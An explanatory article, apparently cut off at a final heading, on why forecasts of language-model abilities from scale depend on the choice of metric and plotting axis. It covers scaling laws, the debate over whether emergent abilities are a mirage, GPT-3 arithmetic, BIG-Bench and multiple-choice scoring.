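# Predicting AI abilities from scale: how the choice of metric and axis makes progress look sudden or steady

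## Metrics, axes and the forecasts they produce

Before a company trains a new large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually wants to know roughly what the model will be able to do. The standard method is to give the same test to a series of smaller models, plot their scores and extend the curve. This works very well for some quantities, but for others the curve stays flat across many models and then rises sharply, so a forecast from the flat part is badly wrong.

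AI abilities are hard to predict partly because the same results can look like a steady climb or a sudden leap, depending on how they are plotted. Whoever draws the plot chooses how to score the answers, how to space the numbers on the vertical axis and what to put on the horizontal axis. These choices also change the forecast for the next model. If the ability is dangerous, a forecast that is too low leaves developers and governments less time to prepare.

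### Scale, compute and loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to give the correct token a higher probability. Scale means the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more for the adjustment that follows, so C is roughly 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026), so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

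Training reduces the per-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because most passages could sensibly continue in more than one way.

Loss falls with scale in a very regular manner. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size, as long as the model had enough data. A common way to write such a relation is

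L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. This is a power law, and a formula of this sort is called a scaling law. If one subtracts the floor and takes logarithms of both sides, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the remaining loss above the floor by the same factor, 10^(−α). The returns diminish quickly. With the exponents of Chinchilla, an influential scaling law from 2022, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put the price of halving that remaining loss at roughly 90 times the compute.

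The term "scaling law" overstates how general these patterns are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats them as regularities within one family of comparable models, which share an architecture, a mixture of training data and a way of splitting text into tokens. Changing any of these can change the constants in the law.

### From loss to a score

People want models to produce correct sums and working programs, and hardly anyone wants a low loss for its own sake. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score for such things. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) worked out how a smooth fall in loss changes the score under different metrics.

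Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives one point if all ten tokens are right and zero otherwise, so the expected score is p¹⁰. Token edit distance counts the additions, deletions and changes needed to correct the answer, and its expected value is about 10(1 − p). As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected edit distance falls from about 5 to 3 to 1, while the expected exact-match score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

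Edit distance is therefore a linear metric, since it changes roughly in proportion to the per-token error rate. Exact match on a long answer is nonlinear, and becomes more so as the answer gets longer. On a one-token answer, exact match equals p, so there is no distortion. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

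A discontinuous metric has an actual step. A multiple-choice question, for example, is usually scored by giving full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. Zhao describes a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question of a test while its accuracy stays at zero, because some wrong answer always remains slightly ahead. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, would improve, falling from 0.98 to 0.30 with two options.

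CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model which can almost do a task may be little more useful than one which can't do it at all. When that is the case, the all-or-nothing score is the one worth forecasting, even though a smooth metric would be more convenient.

The choice of metric can also determine, before anyone collects data, whether small developers are forecast to catch up with large ones. Fogelson and colleagues compared developers whose computing power grows exponentially at different rates. They proved that the gap between the developers' models eventually shrinks to nothing under any metric with an upper limit, but persists or grows under many metrics without one. In chess, for example, a win rate against human champions cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap phone now reaches that limit just as a supercomputer does. A rating of playing strength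 has no upper limit, so the supercomputer can stay ahead by that measure.

Every test also has a resolution, the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest score above zero is 1%. A model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand will score zero on such a test about nine times out of ten, and so look the same as a model that never succeeds.

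### The two axes

The choice of axis affects only how far apart the numbers produced by a metric appear on the page. Readers can easily confuse the axis with the metric because either can make a curve look sudden.

On a linear vertical axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 1% to 2% is as tall as the step from 50% to 51%. On a log axis, they represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as tall as the step from 1% to 10%. A log axis cannot show a score of zero, so poor resolution is a more serious problem there.

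The less familiar logit axis plots ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, where p is the success rate. When p is small, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the axis behaves like a log axis. Near 100% it behaves like a log axis for the failure rate, so going from 99% to 99.9% covers the same distance as going from 0.1% to 1%. A straight line on a logit axis becomes a logistic curve on a linear axis, which is the most common sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises and levels off). The formula needs an adjustment when guessing earns marks. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses ln((acc − a)/(1 − acc)), where acc is the accuracy and a is its floor, for example 0.25 on a test with four options.

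Models in one study often differ in compute by factors of thousands, so researchers normally use a log scale for the horizontal axis; on a linear one, all but the largest models would crowd together at the left edge. Some charts use dates instead of compute. If compute grows by a constant factor every year, equal stretches of time are equal steps in log compute, and the two kinds of chart look alike. But a forecast by date, unlike one by compute, assumes that spending keeps growing, and hardware and training methods keep improving, at their past pace. Fogelson and colleagues note that the growth in spending will last only if revenue keeps up. The research organisation METR plots the length of tasks that models can complete against the models' release dates. The trend is straight when task length is on a log axis and steep when it is on a linear one.

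### Four models and a fifth

An invented example combines these choices. It has four models from one family, each with ten times the training compute of the one before. Each model attempts a task enough times to give a precise success rate.

| Model | Training compute (first model = 1) | Success rate | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| Second | 10 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
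| Third | 100 | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |

With compute on a log axis and success on a linear one, the first three points are close to zero and the fourth is much higher. With success also on a log axis, all four points lie on a straight line. With success on a logit axis, they lie very nearly on a straight line, with steps of 2.30, 2.31 and 2.40 between successive points.

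What will a fifth model do, with ten times the compute of the fourth? The simplest forecast repeats the last step.

On the linear axis, the last step from 1% to 10% was a rise of 9 percentage points, so repeating it gives a forecast of 19%. On the log axis, the same step was a tenfold rise, and repeating it gives 100%. On the logit axis, the odds rose elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Another elevenfold rise gives odds of 11:9, a success rate of 55%.

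The three forecasts use the same data but assume that different quantities grow by equal amounts, and each assumption has a weakness. The linear forecast assumes that the next gain will equal the last, although each gain so far has been ten times the one before it. The log forecast reaches the ceiling immediately and would give a sixth model an impossible 1,000%, so the straight line has to bend somewhere. The logit forecast stays below the ceiling and gives the sixth model 93%, but it assumes that the ceiling is 100%. If a tenth of the questions had faulty answer keys, accuracy might level off near 90%, and nobody could tell this from the four scores in the table.

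If the horizontal axis, compute, is also linear, the jump disappears, because success in this example is exactly proportional to compute. The four points lie on a straight line through the origin, and the line reaches 100% at the fifth model.

### Sharp gains and unpredictable gains

Schaeffer and colleagues separate two properties that people often conflate when they call a gain sudden. A gain is sharp if the score goes from near failure to success over a small range of scale. It is unpredictable if results from smaller models did not show where the rise would come. An emergent ability is usually defined as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict. Some researchers dispute the label for cases such as GPT-3's arithmetic.

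A sharp gain can still be predictable. In the ten-token example, the exact-match score jumps from 2.8% to 35%. A researcher who had seen the per-token probability rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and expected it to reach 0.9 next, could have calculated the 35% in advance.

Progress can also be gradual but hard to predict. Suppose five successive models score 25% on a four-option test, the score expected from guessing, and accuracy then rises by two percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Nobody could tell from the first five scores where this rise would start.

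Better measurement can remove some of the unpredictability. On a 100-question test, the four models in the table would typically score 0, 0, 1 and 10, and the two zeros would hide a perfectly regular trend. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first model succeed at least once. More attempts do not help if the smaller models' true success rate is zero.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

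The log line passes exactly through all four points in the table. A logit line fitted to all four, rather than only the last two, misses each by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The two lines would be hard to tell apart on a chart, but for the fifth model the log line forecasts 100% and the logit line 53%. All four models score in the range where the curves nearly coincide. The forecasts differ because the curves have different shapes near the ceiling, where no model has scored yet.

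Adding more free parameters to the formula does not fix this. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a formula with three extra free parameters will automatically be a better fit to the data it was fitted on, whether or not it predicts accurately at larger scales.

The same error can occur at the other end of a loss curve, where loss approaches its floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used small pilot runs to forecast the loss of larger models on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model, equivalent to overstating the typical probability of the right word by a factor of about 1.6. A formula with a floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6%.

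Sigmoids can fail too, even though they have a built-in ceiling. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tracked one model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, during training. A sigmoid matched the results well up to 80,000 training steps. Accuracy changed gradually, with no sudden jump, but at 1.4 million steps the sigmoid was about 11 percentage points too high.

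Theory does not always predict a single curve shape either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers. It derived both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute as local approximations from a single model of that process. How well the curves predicted later performance varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

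Perhaps the clearest example of a trend that cannot continue is in the original scaling-law paper. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from their straight lines at the largest scales they tried, but they showed that the lines would conflict at larger ones. In their compute law, loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. But by their estimates, the most efficient training adds data only slowly as compute grows, and when data are the bottleneck, loss falls only as about C^(−0.03). The compute law must therefore eventually predict a lower loss than the data allow. They calculated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3, though that figure is uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

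Zhao recommends a more convincing check, which is to fit the curve without the largest runs and see whether it predicts them. Some curves pass this check. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecast the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, with a mean absolute error below 3 percentage points. Its fit excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing, so the result is weak evidence about abilities that small models barely show. Errors can be even smaller when predicting loss. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of 112 runs from runs that used less compute, with an average error of 0.6%. The Chinchilla formula's error on the same data was nearly four times as large.

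A curve that passes a test has been checked only over the range tested. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the slope widens a forecast's error band with each further multiple of compute, and that the band assumes the formula still holds. Success at 6.7 times the compute is a fair reason to trust a forecast at ten times, but a much weaker reason to trust one at a thousand times.

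## GPT-3 arithmetic: exact match against edit distance

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a family of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares their scores on three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. No GPT-3 model falls between those two in size, although the larger one took more than 13 times as much compute to train.

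Other developers' models behaved similarly. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. Some Google models that write short programs barely improved as they grew a hundredfold. Then the share of their programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% as the parameter count doubled to 138 billion. Seven points is a small gain, but extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted it. Ganguli and colleagues contrasted these results with the steady fall in loss. They compared the results to daily weather and the loss to seasonal averages, since the average over many tasks can be predictable when a single task is not.

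Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave such gains their usual name, "emergent", in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used it for abilities on which scores stayed close to random up to some scale and then rose well above random. They plotted scores on eight tasks for five model families, with training compute on a log axis and the score on a linear one. On a mixed set of arithmetic problems, scores began to rise above the random level at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10²³ for Google's LaMDA models, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the skill.

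Their most worrying example is probably Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault and proposed a different design of about the same size. Google's PaLM then beat chance without that change, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's developers knew the model well but had drawn the wrong conclusion from its flat results.

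Several of the eight plots use tasks from BIG-Bench, a benchmark to which 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Scores on most of the tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. The BIG-Bench team also devised a measure of suddenness, called breakthroughness:

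breakthroughness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness is the range of scores divided by the median step, where a step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the median step is 10 and the breakthroughness is 8.5. A long flat stretch makes the median step tiny and the result very large. A test with poor resolution, which records several small models as exact zeros, therefore inflates the measure.

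The safety concern follows from the flat stretch. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might also be absent from every model small enough to study cheaply, then appear in larger ones. Wei and colleagues listed deception and the production of harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models. By the spring of 2023 the idea had appeared in a public letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, which described unpredictable models "with emergent capabilities".

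### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Their paper, which won an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, begins with a short derivation. Suppose that the per-token loss on the correct answers falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here α is negative and c is the model size at which the loss equals 1. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability p of the correct token:

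p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

For an answer of L tokens, the two metrics then work as in the earlier ten-token example, with L in place of ten:

exact match ≈ p^L

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table works this out for five-token answers. It takes α = −1, so that doubling the parameters halves the loss.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Per-token loss | p | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
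| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 6.6 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 23 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

With α = −1, a model's exact-match score on five-token answers equals the score of a model one-fifth its size on one-token answers. Longer answers therefore shift the curve to the right on a log axis for model size, without making it steeper. Progress looks more sudden because the shift pushes small models' scores too close to zero for a test to measure the differences between them.

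Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and don't need that exact formula, but the exponent matters a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss on ordinary text by about 0.95. At that rate, the climb from 3% to 86% in the table would take about 60 doublings. On GPT-3's three-digit sums, an exact-match score of 8% corresponds to a total loss of 2.53 on the answer. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters (3.75 doublings) would reduce that loss to 2.08 and raise the score to 12%, but the real score was 80%.

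The loss on sums must therefore have fallen far faster than the loss on text in general. A smooth scaling law for text does not guarantee that the loss on a particular skill will also fall smoothly, so researchers have to measure that loss separately. Wei and colleagues had done so for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. In all six, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among models whose scores were close to random. This supports the main point of the derivation, that small models were learning something the scores did not show. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, though, the loss curve also bent where the score jumped.

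### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

In March 2023, outside researchers could query four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues gave them two tasks, multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers and adding a pair of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked steady.

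Four points can't show much about the shape of a curve, especially when the last model is 26 times the size of the one before it. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and object that the paper compares its formula with the data only by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test.

A more demanding test kept exact match as the metric but used more questions. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, whereas small models that could not do the arithmetic would have kept scoring zero. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Both results could easily have turned out differently, so they are better evidence than the smooth-looking plots.

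The researchers plotted these results on a log axis, whereas the plots that had caused alarm used a linear one. Berti and colleagues object that changing the axis hides the jump. For several answer lengths, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. They are right that the gain is still sharp, but the extra test questions help show whether it was predictable.

For the other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly in a model, the jump should show up under any sensible metric. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed high breakthroughness for any task and model family. In more than 92% of the cases that Wei had hand-labelled as emergent, the metric was either exact string match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

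The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it needs to be compared with how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics overall. If nearly every task used them, nearly every jump would occur under them, whatever its cause. A better argument is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the others. But that argument depends on the threshold for counting a jump as emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper required a breakthroughness above 100, whereas they would accept 20 or more. Their own example, in which performance rises from 20% to 90%, would fail even the lower threshold.

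Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that a few jumps would appear by chance alone, because at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about 10 model families make tens of thousands of combinations.

LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could re-score them. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and applied the Brier score to the same outputs, and the jumps disappeared. The comparison is clean but small, since Berti and colleagues count only three tasks on which changing the metric removed a jump.

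In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain network size. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network. They can't show that this happened with GPT-3, but they do show that a sharp curve alone is poor evidence of a sudden change.

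### Replotting the jumps with 77 models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) kept the same metric and added more models. A typical emergence plot has about five points per family spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, so a steep but smooth curve can easily look like a step. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families and chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

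Models from different families can't share a compute axis, because some families get much more ability out of the same compute. The researchers therefore built a different horizontal axis from each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They looked for the few weighted combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the most important one, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%. They checked that this overall measure rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a family, then fitted a logistic curve from the three combinations to accuracy on the target task. To make the axis easier to read, they expressed each model's ability as the compute that a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it.

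On this axis, all four tasks followed smooth sigmoids. To test whether the curves could forecast performance, the researchers fitted those for word unscrambling and Persian questions to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many models below the original limit were already close to perfect. They also removed a set of mathematical word problems from the standard tests, since it might have made the prediction too easy. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, often when fitted to models that scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from training compute alone had much larger errors.

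This result counters an argument that Wei made in reply to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He granted that a dense enough series of models might give a smooth curve, but maintained that nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat part. Ruan and colleagues did roughly that for these four tasks, using the original all-or-nothing scores. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, before many of the models later used to test them existed. By September they had added 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that the forecasts held. For arithmetic, this test is probably easier than it sounds, because strong models score near the ceiling and any sigmoid predicts a score close to 100%.

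The method also requires more information than a developer has before training. The new model's position on the horizontal axis depends on its scores on the standard tests, so the developer must first estimate those scores from compute, using earlier models of the same family. Fitting a logistic curve also requires a few models whose scores have begun to rise above the floor.

### Unequal digits and arbitrary credit

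The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent, which can make its predicted exact-match score badly wrong. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 70% of the time would score 17% if its errors were independent. It would score 70% if it got either the whole sum right or every digit wrong, and zero if every answer had one or two wrong digits, equally often. The expected number of wrong digits is 1.5 in all three cases, so the edit distance cannot distinguish between them.

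Some digits are also harder than others. The last digit of 4237 + 5487 depends only on 7 + 7, while the middle digits also depend on carries. *Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale* (2024) suggests that models may infer the first and last digits of an answer from patterns in their training data and make up the middle ones. Suppose a model gets each outer digit of a five-digit answer right 99% of the time and each of the three inner digits right 50% of the time, for an average of about 70%. Using that average in p^L gives an exact-match accuracy of 16%, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 12%.

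Loss is a better guide to exact match than edit distance. When a model samples its answer, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The total loss on an answer therefore gives the exact chance of success on that question, whether or not the errors are independent. But converting the average loss over a whole test into a probability can give the wrong expected score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 0.1% chance on the rest. Its expected score is 45%, but the average loss converts to 3%. A forecaster would have to convert the loss separately for each question.

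Another objection is that partial credit doesn't measure arithmetic at all. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which answers 2724 to the sum above, instead of 9724, gets only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. Edit distance gives that answer the same score as 9725, which misses by 1, and neither answer shows whether the model understands addition. This is a good reason not to read the smooth curve as steady growth in understanding. It's a weaker objection to forecasting with the curve, because for that purpose the metric only has to follow the per-token probabilities.

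Wei and colleagues had already reported that some tasks also jumped under scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares the words and phrases in a model's text with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. In their example, it gives zero to a perfect three-word answer because it looks for matching runs of four words. This explains some of these jumps, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) and other later work found abrupt changes under properly continuous metrics too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

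In the original paper, Schaeffer and his coauthors wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but explicitly left open whether language models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI that if human-level general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Tests on two kinds of arithmetic problem and a handful of BIG-Bench tasks don't support a claim that broad.

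### The score that users care about

Even if we could fully explain why exact match jumps, this all-or-nothing score may still be the one worth forecasting, as CSET points out. Wei gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, argues that one of the best ways to discover what a model can do is to release it and see what people use it for. People use models for tasks the models complete successfully, so they first notice a new ability by the all-or-nothing score. Researchers then look for a linear metric that would have predicted it. DeepMind suggests that this may be hindsight bias, and doubts that anyone can reliably predict the all-or-nothing score from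 the linear one.

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, uses the analogy of an athlete in training who can jump a little higher each month, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain in a short time. A coach who measures jump height and knows the height of the hurdle can predict when the athlete will clear it.

The best reply to the objection accepts exact match as the thing to forecast and uses the smooth metric only as a step towards that forecast. In the ten-token example, a forecast of the per-token probability gave the exact-match score in advance. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could do this, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had found that the loss improved before the jump, but they could not tell from the loss where the jump would come.

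Schaeffer and colleagues did not supply that evidence either. They had results from all four GPT-3 models when they drew their curves, and never fitted a curve to the three smaller models to predict the largest. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a proper test. Researchers score models below the jump with a continuous metric, fit a curve to those scores, use it to predict the scale at which the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply, and compare the prediction with what happens. A sudden break in the continuous metric itself would count against the mirage explanation.

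Attempts at this kind of forecast have had mixed results. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Straight lines fitted to all but the five best models predicted those five models' performance on every intermediate step, but failed on the last one. In at least one half of the benchmark, the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to need a new ability. The researchers think that errors from the earlier steps accumulate. If they are right, multiplying the forecasts for the separate steps should have worked better than extending the line for the final score, though this remains a hypothesis.

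*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measured tiny success rates by using very large numbers of attempts. For the tasks showing emergence, it only fitted the curves and reported that predicting them was still a long way off. A comparison of 25 training datasets, summarised in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, was more encouraging. Metrics based on the probability of the correct answer made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable, using 0.01% of the target models' compute. But that comparison was about choosing a good dataset, which is easier than predicting the scale at which a score will rise above zero.

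Of the work described here, the forecasts by Ruan and colleagues come closest to meeting Wei's demand, because they predict the score people care about for models not used in the fit. They still required a known task with a ready-made test. *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues that the reply doesn't extend beyond such tasks. Many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, and people often can't say what the steps are until something has solved the task. A forecaster then doesn't know what threshold a model must reach, or that there is one.

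*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that a literature search found only a few tasks on which one increase in scale took a model family from guessing to above 90%. They include a set of mathematical word problems for GPT-3 and, for GPT-4, Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had picked because larger models tended to do worse on it. Both gains came with roughly a tenfold or greater increase in compute. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points, which would still be enough to take a model from failing at a task to doing it half the time.

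## Multiple-choice tests: from smooth probabilities to uneven accuracy

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo re-scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score in 2023, the sudden jumps disappeared. This suggested that replacing all-or-nothing grades with continuous ones could make test results predictable. A year later, the same three researchers and several others found that this change isn't enough. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), they traced the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step to see where its link with compute weakens.

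### From a log-probability to a mark

In the multiple-choice tests discussed here, a program gives the model the question followed by each listed answer in turn, and records the probability that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. The model doesn't write an answer itself. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Undoing the logarithm gives the answer's probability among everything the model could have written next. This probability is often small, even when it is higher than that of every other listed answer, because the text could continue in many other ways.

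The program then ignores everything that is not on the list and works out the correct answer's share of what remains:

share = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the listed answers)

Accuracy depends only on which of these shares is largest, and the Brier score on how far all of them are from the truth.

Many testers also correct for length, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, normalises each answer's probability by its length in characters before choosing the largest.

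The first two quantities depend only on the correct answer. The share and everything calculated after it also depend on the wrong answers.

### A better model that loses the mark

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and one wrong answer 0.01, while the other listed answers have probabilities near zero. A larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer to 0.04 but raises the probability of that wrong answer to 0.05.

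| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer's share | 67% | 44% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is better by the first two measures and worse by the last three. Both probabilities can rise together if the model learns what kind of answer the question needs, such as the name of a chemical element, before it learns which element is correct. If the next model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.08 and the wrong answer 0.06, it gets the question right again. Across the three models, the log-probability of the correct answer improves steadily, while accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1.

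A model can give a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked at an MMLU question asking where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave it an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy". Wu and Lo think that these models overlooked the word "doesn't". A model that learned more physics but still missed that word would give the wrong answer an even higher probability.

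### Measuring the damage question by question

To find out how often this happens, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In two of the families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, they compared models of different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. For others, they compared snapshots of a single model saved during training, so compute rose only because the model had trained on more text.

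For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. A correlation of 1 means more compute always went with a better score, and a correlation near 0 means no consistent relation. Most studies average the scores over a whole test first, which would have hidden the flips in the example above.

On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, scores on about 90% of questions had a correlation with scale above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Turning the log-probability back into a probability does not affect rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Using the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the answer choices cut the figure to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed little, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other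 benchmarks showed the same pattern. Across all benchmarks, model families and several summary statistics, this ordering of the metrics held 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of correlation.

The extra loss from accuracy comes partly from the method. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the result is consistent with steady improvement with scale, but the rank correlation is just 0.58 because the other seven models tie at zero. If all eight get it right, the correlation is undefined, although that score should be very easy to forecast. The fall from 90% to 40% is more convincing because a share can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare.

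Correlation is also only a proxy for predictability. The researchers had the scores of every model in each family and did not fit curves to the smaller models' scores to predict those of the larger models. Their results show at which step the correlation with compute weakens, but not how large the forecast errors would be.

### What this corrects in the 2023 account

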